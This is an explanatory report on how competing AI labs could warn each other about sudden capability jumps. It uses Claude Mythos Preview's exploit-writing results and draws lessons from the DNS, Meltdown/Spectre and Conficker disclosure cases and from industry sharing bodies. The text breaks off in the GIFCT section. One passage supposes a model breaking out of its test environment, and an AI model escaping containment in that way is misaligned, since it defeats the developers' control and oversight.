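# How rival AI developers could share safety warnings and act together when capabilities jump

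## What would rival safety teams need to tell each other, and what stops them?

A small number of companies, called frontier developers or labs, train the most capable AI models. In the United States they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Their safety staff test new models for dangerous abilities and work out what protections each one needs before customers can use it. The labs compete for the same customers but use similar methods, so a dangerous ability that appears in one lab's model tends to appear in a competitor's some months later.

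A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is so large and fast that existing safeguards, tests or release plans are no longer adequate. No particular test score marks the threshold, because it depends on how well labs have prepared. An improvement that catches labs without a working safeguard would count even if it were smaller than one they had all foreseen and guarded against, which would not. The first lab to see a jump may know something that its competitors need within days, before they release a similar model. Commercial rivalry and competition law both give it reasons to keep quiet.

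### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that proved far better than its predecessors at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), compares it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave both models flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox web browser and asked for exploits, meaning working attacks built on those flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway, to control of a processor register, in 29 more cases.

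In another comparison, researchers tested the models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-tier scale, with complete control of the program at the top. The best result for Opus 4.6 was a single crash on the third tier. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the exploits to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which every lab is pursuing. A month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

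All three parts of the definition apply. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's existing security tests, so the researchers turned to hunting for unknown flaws in real software instead. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it still had to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them first on a less risky model. It wrote in the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) that the "large increase in capabilities" led it to decide against general release.

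Anthropic instead gave the model to organizations that could use it for defense, under the name Project Glasswing. According to the system card, Anthropic first used the model internally on February 24. By the announcement six weeks later, on April 7, many partners had already been working with it for several weeks. The named partners included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI and also run much of the world's critical software, but not OpenAI or Meta. More than 40 other organizations also got access, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Partners used the model to search software for flaws. This is different from helping Google's AI safety staff prepare for Google's next model, though access may have helped with that too.

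### What OpenAI did next, and what it could have used sooner

OpenAI reached a similar kind of release eleven weeks later. In April it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive security work, to thousands of developers, which Neowin described as the opposite of Anthropic's approach. In May it offered the newer GPT-5.5-Cyber only to a limited group of defenders. Then two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next general model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. The plan was to start with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026).

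The preview began on June 26. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that its strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, while producing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's own trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack unaided. OpenAI complied with the government's request but said in the same post that such a process should not become the long-term default.

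Suppose that Anthropic had briefed OpenAI's safety team in early March. In a sentence or two, it could have given the most valuable warning, that general improvements in coding now produce working exploits without special training and that OpenAI should check for this before its next release. It could also have explained which tests no longer separated strong models from weaker ones, and how to build a better test. Anthropic did publish a method in Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, but on May 22, more than six weeks after the announcement. A rival could also have used early results on which filters stopped dangerous requests and which ones hindered legitimate security work. It would not have needed Anthropic's training methods or the details of any unpatched flaw.

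It is hard to judge how much difference this would have made. OpenAI's staff could read Anthropic's public account from April 7, and their own models were improving quickly at the same tasks. With a private warning, they would have learned the basic fact at most six weeks earlier, though they might have gained more time on the details.

### How little time there is

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long tasks take human experts, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that this horizon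 doubles about every 3.6 months.

At that pace, a delay of *t* months multiplies the horizon by 2^(*t*/3.6). A six-week delay adds about 30%, and the eleven weeks between the Mythos announcement and the GPT-5.6 preview add roughly two thirds. Three days add only 2%, so the trend alone does not make a delay of a few days important. Such a delay matters because of particular events, such as a rival launching within days or an attacker already having the technique.

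Measurement takes time as well. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation. It added its estimate for Mythos Preview on May 8, a month after the model was announced, with a notice that its tasks could no longer give reliable readings above 16 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also struggled to keep up. In November 2025 it estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Nobody could yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single leap, but a safety team with a launch date ahead has much the same problem either way.

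Labs also have limited time to act before open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, catch up. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites an estimate by the British institute that these models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber capabilities, down from an estimated six to ten months in 2025. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous cyber capability, labs can't switch off access or filter requests, because the model runs on other people's computers.

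### Four kinds of coordination

"Working together on safety" can mean several quite different things:

- Warning a rival: one lab tells another that models of a certain strength have started to write working browser exploits.
- Sharing a fix: one lab gives another a filter that blocks requests for such exploits.
- Testing together: researchers at UC Berkeley built ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploit writing, in collaboration with OpenAI and other frontier labs.
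- Delaying together: two labs agree to keep their exploit-writing models with vetted defenders for the same three months.

One safety team can warn another in a few words, but sharing a fix may mean handing over code or data that took a company months to produce. A joint delay may require sharing almost no technical information, but it changes what customers can buy. The limited releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 looked similar from outside, but neither company presented them as a joint delay. Anthropic announced its own decision, and OpenAI acted at the government's request.

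The case for acting jointly is strongest where one lab's restraint achieves little alone. Just Security gives the example of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it similar abilities. If three labs have comparable models and two restrict access, a company that wants to copy those abilities can use the third.

Urgent warnings between rivals also differ from the notices that a lab might have to give a government. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange some safety information under a voluntary agreement. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. It defines information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, mostly before anything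 has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is containing and repairing the damage as it unfolds, with the affected developer in the lead.

When a model breaks out of its test environment, its developer responds by shutting it down and tracing what it touched, reports by notifying a regulator, and shares by telling other labs how it got out so that they can check their own test environments. Doing one of these does not accomplish the others. The Forum points out that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the capacity to act on the report, and that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum exposes them to reporting duties.

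In this scheme, a warning about a capability jump is a form of information sharing but needs the speed of incident response. The Forum's agreement covers what it calls capabilities of concern, which are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or offensive cyberattacks. But the Forum describes sharing as generally proactive, with no defined trigger, whereas a warning about a capability jump has an obvious trigger and is useful only for a short time.

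### What stops a lab from passing on a warning

Trade secrets are an obstacle because the evidence for a jump is often commercially valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but struck out most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Safety teams at OpenAI and Google work for those other developers. Anthropic did show METR the material, so it objected to competitors seeing the evidence, but not to all outsiders seeing it.

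The wish to stay ahead can discourage a lab from sharing even a bare warning, because a competitor can learn from it what has become possible and where to look. The dangerous ability may also be a selling point. OpenAI's launch post presented parity with Mythos Preview in exploit writing as an achievement, a few paragraphs before describing the safeguards that this ability made necessary. A lab that warns a rival about a jump in capabilities cannot be sure whether the rival will slow down and test or speed up to match it.

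Some details could do harm if they leaked. When Carlini and colleagues published their account, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and a precise description of any of them would have helped attackers. The researchers instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the documents they held back. A hash reveals nothing about a document's contents, but once the document is released, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it existed earlier and has not changed. Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify.

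A developer has some reason to doubt a rival's warning, because a company gains publicity by calling its product too powerful to release and would gain more if a rival then held back its own. Days before OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, its chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's handling of Mythos as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the automated news site Machine Herald (2026). Governments wanted an independent check, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood recounts, and Britain's institute could supply one because it had run the same kinds of cyber tests on AI models since 2023.

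The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed a "step up" over earlier models, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* noted that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself. Anthropic's warning was therefore right about the direction and size of the change, but it did not follow that the model could break into any well-defended company. A rival's safety team would have wanted to know about both the improvement and the limits, and had no way to establish either without access to the model.

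Antitrust law is the remaining obstacle, and the one labs mention most readily. It bars rivals from agreeing to charge more, sell less or divide up customers, because buyers then pay more for worse products. Calls between safety teams don't concern prices, but competitors who regularly discuss unreleased products may end up making agreements about them. An agreement to hold back a model leaves customers with less choice, even if the motive is good.

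According to Just Security, company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs directly, and official guidance on a specific plan often takes months. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust worries had made its members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at all. His testimony is good evidence of caution on one topic. Just Security's broader claim that antitrust fear is a central cause of silence rests partly on off-the-record remarks by lab employees, and the people who wrote the article had developed a proposal for changing the law. A company may also find it easier to cite legal risk than to admit that it wants to beat its rivals. Anthropic's April account reached every rival at once without a private conversation with any of them, and it withheld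 only technical details that would have helped attackers.

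## How have competing firms fixed an urgent shared flaw in secret?

When several companies' products share a security flaw, a general public warning like Anthropic's in April 2026 is rarely enough. Each company needs the details to repair its own product, but publishing those details would show attackers how to break in. Software and hardware makers have therefore developed coordinated disclosure, in which those who can fix a flaw learn of it privately and the public learns on an agreed date. Competitors used it for an internet-wide flaw in 2008 and for flaws in several makers' processors in 2017. In 2009 a looser alliance of rivals fought a computer worm that was already spreading.

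### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has spent decades passing reports of flaws from researchers to companies. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told the US Senate on the center's behalf that the routine is "largely a solved problem" between one researcher and one company, but not among many companies. The harder case is the subject of FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), the work of an international association of security response teams. The process usually has five steps:

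1. Finding: a researcher discovers a flaw and reports it to the product's maker, or to a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC if the flaw affects many makers or the maker doesn't answer. The maker checks that the flaw is real and how much harm it could do.
2. Choosing whom to tell: the maker or coordinator works out which other companies have the same flaw and which of them can help to fix it.
3. Embargo: everyone who knows agrees to keep quiet until a set date while engineers write and test fixes.
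4. Simultaneous fix: the companies release their fixes on the same day, because attackers can study one company's fix and work out the flaw in everyone else's product.
5. Publication: the companies tell the public what was wrong and how serious it is. Customers still have to install the fix, and they remain exposed until they do.

Most of the arguments are about whom to tell. Each additional company makes a leak more likely, but a company that isn't told will have no fix ready. Manion would first tell the companies that made the faulty component, because they can do the most to repair it, and then the companies that build it into their own products. In rare cases, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and ISACs (bodies through which firms in one industry exchange security warnings) should also hear before the public. Coordinators sometimes wait until shortly before publication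 to tell a company, because its own rules require it to publish quickly.

If the secret gets out early, FIRST advises companies to set a new timetable for the repair, find out how much has leaked and tell customers about any stopgap, even one that makes the product work worse. The group can expel a member that leaked. Companies have no such power over an outside researcher, who can publish at any time, but few researchers do so without warning. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% published everything immediately.

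### The DNS flaw of 2008

Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could plant false addresses in DNS servers to send a website's visitors to a fake copy. Many companies made DNS software, and most of their products had the flaw.

Kaminsky told a small circle of companies and government officials. Paul Vixie, an internet pioneer, and US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, helped him bring engineers from Microsoft, Cisco and other firms to a closely guarded meeting at Microsoft's campus on March 31, as the security company Sophos recounted that July. Some flew in without knowing what the flaw was, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. The group chose a stopgap that was fairly easy to install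 and did not reveal exactly what was wrong, and agreed to release it together on July 8.

The stopgap made each server send its queries from a randomly chosen port, which is a numbered channel on the machine, so that anyone forging a reply had to guess one more number. One DNS program had used this method since 1999, FIRST notes, and people had stressed its importance on public mailing lists, yet many other makers did nothing for nine years, until Kaminsky demonstrated a practical attack. His demonstration and a private meeting led them to act in about three months.

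*Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* (Claburn, 2008) reports that more than 80 vendors took part in the DNS fix. In their joint announcement, which Securosis (2008) reproduced, the vendors called the release the largest synchronized security update in the history of the internet. Kaminsky later said that no company had balked at the expense.

The engineers had kept the secret for 99 days. Kaminsky planned to withhold the technical details for another 29, until a conference on August 6, so that customers could install the fix, but the details leaked after 13 days. CircleID's *Kaminsky DNS Bug Disclosure* dates the leak to July 21, the publication of attack code to July 23 and the first report of possible attacks to July 28.

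Those outside the circle ran DNS servers, and most could begin work only on July 8. VentureBeat reported that 86% of visitors to Kaminsky's test page were unprotected in the first days, and that more than half still were later. Visitors were not a random sample, so these figures are only a rough guide. Kaminsky told the audience in Las Vegas that a majority of the Fortune 500 companies had protected their machines by August 6, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet security flaw described as worst in 10 years* (2008). The leak came after the vendors had finished their work, and it hurt customers who had not yet protected their servers.

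### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017 to 2018

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and starting on them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of fast memory. Meltdown and Spectre are flaws that let a malicious program use those traces to infer data it should not be able to read, such as passwords and encryption keys. They are most dangerous on cloud servers, where many customers' programs share one machine.

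Researchers at several institutions found the flaws independently. One was Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. On June 1, 2017, the researchers reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm, three competing processor designers. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, but it extended the period to January 9, 2018, after consulting the companies working on fixes, as Intel (2018) explained in a letter to Congress.

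Word then spread slowly and unevenly, according to several people involved. *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018) gives Arm's account, and *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019) gives that of the developers who maintain the core of the Linux operating system. TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reports the account that staff of Google, Microsoft and the Linux company Red Hat gave at a conference.

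| Date | Who learned of the flaws | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm | TechTarget |
| By about June 11 | Companies that design their own processors on Arm's architecture | Kim |
| Mid-July | Google's own incident response team | TechTarget |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others | Gleixner |
| September or late November (accounts differ) | Red Hat | Gleixner; TechTarget |
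| December 21 | Linux developers responsible for Intel-type processors, about Spectre | Gleixner |
| January 3, 2018 | US-CERT, CERT/CC and the public | Intel |

Google's response team heard 45 days late because the chipmakers assumed Horn had already told it. Nobody brought in browser makers until late October, when Microsoft showed that an attack could work through a browser. Intel dealt with each Linux company through a separate team and did not let the companies talk to each other. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, told eWeek (2018) that some of his colleagues had heard only rumors by October 25, and had heard those only because another operating system company had pressed Intel to speak to them.

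In early November, five months into an embargo of about seven, the chipmakers, the researchers and a few other companies finally met in one room. Matt Linton of Google said that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another." Paul Turner, a Google engineer, explained Retpoline, a defense he had devised, to Microsoft and the others. "Who shares mitigations with competitors?" Eric Doerr of Microsoft asked afterwards. He called the meeting the turning point.

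By then the secret was already getting out. Linux developers work in public, and the patches they posted from October puzzled outsiders. One outsider, quoted in Willison (2018), thought the change looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline." In November a researcher spotted the matching change in a test version of Windows. According to Changelog's *Keeping Spectre Secret*, a team at Graz University of Technology that knew nothing of the embargo completed its own working attack on December 3 and emailed Intel, which took nine days to answer. After a report in The Register, Google published on January 3, six days early. Doerr was surprised that the secret had lasted so long, since thousands of people knew it.

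The fixes were faulty. Gleixner counted three competing sets of Linux patches for Spectre, all of them broken, and blamed a lack of information for unproductive arguments. Manion listed other failures. Intel's update made some machines unstable, and a Windows update stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting. An early Meltdown fix for Windows 7 created a worse flaw than the one it was meant to repair, because it let any user take complete control of the computer.

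The early leak only partly explains why the Linux developers had so little time to prepare. They got the details of Spectre 13 days before publication, and would have had 19 days if the embargo had held. Most of the seven months had passed before Intel told them what they needed to know.

Smaller organizations were less prepared. The team behind FreeBSD, another free operating system, learned of the flaws in late December and on January 3 still could not estimate when its patches would be ready. The cloud company DigitalOcean told customers that Intel's strict embargo had limited the company's own ability to understand the effects, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*.

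### What Congress asked

On January 24, 2018, the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced letters to Apple, Amazon, AMD, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft. The committee asked who had proposed the embargo and why, when the companies had told US-CERT and CERT/CC, and whether they had considered the effects on critical infrastructure and other technology firms. It also asked what practices they had followed and what they had learned. Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reports that the committee wanted to know why hospitals, manufacturers and energy companies had heard nothing.

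SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018) found from the seven companies' replies that none had told US-CERT or CERT/CC about the flaws before they were made public. US-CERT had helped bring vendors together over an earlier flaw in 2008. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, Senator John Thune said that IBM was the only company the senators had written to that reported contacting the government beforehand (MeriTalk, 2018). Senator Bill Nelson objected that Intel's Chinese customers had heard before the US government did (Bay News 9, 2018).

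Intel replied that it had planned to brief governments before January 9 and that until then it had told only companies that could help. It argued that operators of power stations and hospitals could not have sped up the fixes, and that telling them would have made a leak more likely. That is a reasonable answer about writing fixes, but Thune and Representative Greg Walden were concerned about installing them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes their letter, which said that late notice increases the danger for companies that must test patches extensively before using them.

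Manion judged the process "reasonably successful" because rival chipmakers had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had gone too far in trying to prevent a leak. CERT/CC normally tells more people, and in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years he knew of only a few leaks from organizations it had told, and none from the US government's response teams. Manion worked for CERT/CC, which the companies had bypassed, so he had some interest in having more people told, but the record he described is better evidence than Intel's general warning about leaks.

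A company with customers in many countries also has to decide which governments to tell about a flaw, and when. Microsoft had a program that gave approved governments five days' notice of flaws. Under that rule, they would have heard about Meltdown on January 4, a day after the public did.

Some practices changed. Arm briefed the US Department of Homeland Security on a fourth variant of the flaws before publication. The Linux developers set up a permanent procedure, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*. A company that reports a hardware flaw should now list everyone else who knows, so that everyone informed can talk to each other. The company has five working days to object to adding an expert, and silence counts as consent. The developers have no legal body that could sign a non-disclosure agreement, so each pledges secrecy instead, and anyone who breaks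 the pledge loses access to the current case and all later ones. Intel, AMD, Arm, Microsoft and others have each named a contact person for the procedure.

### The Conficker Working Group, 2009

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through Windows machines whose owners had not installed a fix Microsoft had released four weeks earlier. The flaw was public and attackers were already using it, so nobody could keep it under embargo.

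Every day, the infected machines all used a formula to generate the same new list of 250 random-looking domain names, then tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author knew the formula and could take command of millions of computers by registering just one of the names. Researchers reconstructed the formula from the worm's code, which let them work out each day's list in advance and register or block all 250 names first.

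In late 2008, the security firm FireEye led a similar defense against another network of infected machines, but could not afford to continue beyond about two weeks. This time many more organizations shared the work. Microsoft worked with VeriSign, NeuStar and Afilias, which ran competing domain registries, and with competing antivirus companies such as Symantec and F-Secure. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, waived its fees. The group opened a mailing list on January 28, 2009, met in Atlanta on February 3 and 4, and announced itself on February 12. By then it had registered every name for the next ten days. Route Fifty (2011) reported that the group included more than 30 companies, registrars, universities and government agencies.

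The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from April 1, spread over 116 top-level domains, most of them national ones such as .cn. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to block the names. Most agreed, although a few said their laws did not allow it. China's registry had already agreed to block the earlier names, more readily than members had expected. On April 1 the group blocked every name.

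The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, rests on interviews with 15 members of the group. They considered their biggest success to be that Conficker's author had not gained control of the infected machines. This claim is fair for the older versions, but less so for the new one. The author had moved nearly a million machines to the new version, some through two or three domain names that volunteers failed to register in March. On April 8 the author used a direct link between those machines, which didn't depend on domain names, to install spam software and fake antivirus warnings.

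Members judged their efforts to clean up infected computers much more harshly. At least five million machines were still infected, and one interviewee called the result an "absolute failure." Others thought the group could never have cleaned them up. The Rendon Group's report largely gives the members' own verdict, because the people interviewed also commented on the draft, but several had insisted that it not gloss over the failures.

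The group could start fast because its core members already knew each other. One member estimated that 80 to 90% of the names would be the same on any similar effort. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* also lists trust as critical. But relying on acquaintances left some useful people uninvited, and trust weakened as the group grew. By late March the main mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams.

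Competition caused friction mostly over publicity. When an article in early February credited two companies with a plan to register the domains, others complained that the two were taking credit for everyone's work. A company could use data about infected machines to sell cleaning services, so the members stored the data at Georgia Tech, a university they all regarded as neutral, and agreed on who could use it for what. Most who commented on the government's role said it took information and gave none back. They also recommended hiring two or three paid staff, since volunteers with other jobs had no time to double-check the lists.

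### How a capability jump differs from a software flaw

In all these cases, the rivals shared a problem before anyone called a meeting. The DNS companies' products and the chipmakers' processors had the flaws, and Conficker threatened every internet company's customers. Learning about the problem gave competitors nothing new to sell. In a capability jump, by contrast, only one lab has the new ability at first, and a warning can point its competitors toward something they could sell.

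One of FIRST's rules comes close to covering a lab whose unreleased model unexpectedly starts writing browser exploits. Under the rule, the maker of a product still under development normally need not tell anyone about a flaw, because the product has no users to harm. FIRST makes exceptions when similar products may have the same flaw or when the flaw is of a new kind, and the lab would have both reasons to speak up. FIRST also acknowledges that companies sometimes keep quiet to gain a competitive advantage, and it advises them to cooperate for the sake of their common customers.

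Some AI problems do match the older pattern. If one trick got past the filters on several labs' models, those labs would all have the same flaw at once. They could then handle it much as the DNS companies did, by meeting privately and releasing their fixes together.

A larger difference is how much the remedy hurts a company's business. None of the three cases is a precedent for a joint delay. Fixing Meltdown and Spectre slowed down busy servers, but no company could hope to win customers by leaving its products unprotected. The chipmakers agreed on when to talk about the flaws, but they kept selling processors throughout the embargo, and nobody asked them to stop. A lab that gives a rival a filter against dangerous requests is doing roughly what Google did with Retpoline. But a lab that holds back a model loses revenue every day, and a competitor that releases a similar one can take its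 customers.

AI labs could also rely on personal trust, but they would have to build it before they need it. The Conficker group went from its first mailing list to a public launch in about two weeks because its members had worked together before. The processor companies lost five months partly because their staff had not, and Christopher Robinson of Red Hat said the relationships they then formed made later variants easier to handle. Researchers at rival AI labs have worked together on some projects, such as the ExploitGym benchmark, but company lawyers discourage direct contact. The Linux developers' penalty for leaking works because nobody wants to be left out of the next case. A similar penalty would be weaker among labs that seldom had anything to tell each other.

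The work would also have no obvious end date. The DNS and processor companies needed secrecy only until patch day, and the worm's own code set the April 1 deadline. Labs can improve their filters, but the ability stays in the model. The nearest thing to a deadline is a competitor's launch date, which the competitor normally keeps secret. Conficker's aftermath may be the better comparison. Registries kept asking how long they would have to block domain names, and nobody had an answer. The members' most common advice to their earlier selves was to prepare for a longer effort.

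Embargoes as long as the earlier ones would also be too slow. The DNS companies kept their secret for 99 days and the processor companies for 216. At METR's estimated pace, the time horizon of AI models grows by almost 90% in 99 days and almost quadruples in 216.

A bare warning can go out much sooner. FIRST describes a limited advance notice, in which a company announces that a serious flaw exists, which product has it, the worst it could do and when the details will follow. On April 28, 2016, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced that fixes for several serious flaws would come out on May 3, which gave users five days to prepare. A lab could issue a similar notice before it had a remedy, but it would have to reveal more than OpenSSL did, because a rival safety team has to know which ability has jumped before it can test for it, while OpenSSL's users could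 prepare without knowing what kind of flaw was coming.

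## Which standing bodies let competitors act fast?

The companies repairing Meltdown and Spectre took five months to bring their engineers together in one room. Competitors can avoid that delay by setting up a permanent body beforehand, with a membership list, secrecy rules and a way to reach everyone at short notice. Banks, technology vendors, social media companies and nuclear power operators have each done this. The social media companies have the clearest public record of how fast they act, and the nuclear operators' body has the most power over its members.

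### FS-ISAC: anonymous warnings among banks

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) lets banks warn each other about cyberattacks, fraud and physical threats. Its *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022, allow only regulated financial firms and their trade associations to become full members. Companies that sell security products can join with less access. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum for regulators and supervisors. They cannot use the members' channels, except for authorized staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own systems. A bank can therefore tell its competitors about an attack without its supervisor reading the message.

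A bank that spots an attack can report it through an alert system called SHARE, or by email or chat. Software confirms that the sender is a member, extracts technical traces of the attack and compares them with earlier reports. Analysts assess the submission, and FS-ISAC alerts the relevant groups of members, naming the bank only if it agrees. Members can also receive a feed that their security software reads directly. In a crisis, FS-ISAC can contact members individually and hold a call. The rules set no deadline for any of these steps.

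Anonymity protects a bank from embarrassment and makes it harder for competitors to exploit the news, but it also makes the warning harder for recipients to judge. At a 2016 workshop on standards for similar bodies, participants asked how they could trust information from an anonymous source, according to the ISAO Standards Organization's *Breakout Session The What* (2016). FS-ISAC checks the sender's identity itself and then removes the name. Removing the name would protect an AI lab less well than a bank, because there are many banks but perhaps only one lab with a model that can do what the warning describes, and its rivals could guess which lab that is.

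FS-ISAC labels everything it handles under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a system of colors that tells recipients how far they may pass something on:

- **Red:** only the original recipients may see it.
- **Amber:** recipients may share it with colleagues who need to know, and with contractors who help protect the organization and have promised secrecy.
- **Green:** recipients may share it with peers and trusted partners, but not through public channels.
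- **White:** anyone may see it, subject to copyright.

A message without a label counts as amber. Other bodies use a newer version with five labels. RH-ISAC's *Data Handling Policy*, which covers retail and hospitality companies, requires anyone who wants to share a message more widely than its label allows to get the source's explicit permission. The labels save time because members agree to the rules once, when they join, and need no new contract for each warning. Members only promise to follow the rules, and they can break that promise. FS-ISAC holds former members to it too.

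A warning's color label controls who sees it but not what they do with it, so FS-ISAC's confidentiality clause limits members to uses such as reducing risk in their own organizations. CI-ISAC, an Australian body for critical infrastructure, goes further. Its *CI ISAC Operating Rules v6.0* (2026) prohibits participants from taking "any competitive advantage" over one another from anything they learn there. A lab that feared helping a rival's product team would want such a rule, though it would struggle to prove that the rival's new feature had come from the warning.

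FS-ISAC also bars members from organizing boycotts or discussing prices, business plans and other competitively sensitive details. Each bank decides for itself how to respond to an alert. AI labs that adopted the same rules could warn each other about browser exploits but could not discuss when to release the models that write those exploits.

Banks take part because a criminal who succeeds against one will probably try the same method on others. But submissions are voluntary, so a bank can read every alert and contribute none. FS-ISAC gives members a modest reason to contribute by considering their sharing record when they apply to join the committees that set regional threat levels. It also discourages padding by not counting public news as a submission unless the bank can connect it to something that happened at the bank itself.

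US community banks and credit unions with under $1 billion in assets can choose a limited form of participation in FS-ISAC. They receive only the warnings that FS-ISAC considers critical to the whole sector and cannot use the members' platforms, so they miss routine alerts that might help them stop ordinary attacks.

### ICASI: a small club of technology vendors

In June 2008, while Microsoft and Cisco were secretly preparing the DNS fix, Microsoft announced the Industry Consortium for Advancement of Security on the Internet (ICASI), a permanent body for security problems that affect several companies' products. Microsoft's *News from FIRST 2008* (2008) lists the other founders as Cisco, IBM, Intel and Juniper Networks. The founders told Converge Digest that attacks were becoming more sophisticated and that customers now ran many companies' products together, making problems harder for one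 vendor to handle alone.

ICASI was for global companies, which formed what security staff call a trust group, a small circle of people who share sensitive information because they know each other. This kept the risk of a leak low, but it offered nothing to small projects such as FreeBSD, which had to fix many of the same flaws. Vumetric (2021) listed ICASI's achievements, which included a standard format for describing flaws, principles for a joint response plan and help with the FIRST guidelines on multi-party disclosure.

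Meltdown and Spectre were the kind of problem ICASI existed to handle. Intel and Microsoft had helped found it nine years earlier, yet Intel was still slow to tell Microsoft about the flaws. A standing body gives companies a channel for sharing confidential information, but each company still decides whether to use it.

ICASI joined FIRST on May 28, 2021, and dissolved as an independent organization. Help Net Security's *ICASI integrates into FIRST PSIRT SIG to enhance the incident response industry* (2021) presented the move as a way to expand the work. The move also suggests that a handful of large vendors no longer saw enough reason to maintain a separate group when a broader body could do the same job.

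### GIFCT: a joint protocol that runs in hours

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) tries to stop attackers from spreading videos of their violence across social media. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), it had 39 members by the end of 2025, including Anthropic, which joined that year. It had 44 by November 2026, as GIFCT (2026) announced after its annual forum.

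An applicant to GIFCT must publicly ban terrorist content, handle users' complaints and appeals, regularly publish figures on what it removes, and commit to respecting human rights, among other conditions. These requirements are harder for a small company to meet, so GIFCT's staff help applicants for free. Three companies published their first transparency reports in 2025 with this help.

Members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use a common database of hashes, which here means digital fingerprints of images, videos and documents. It works as follows:

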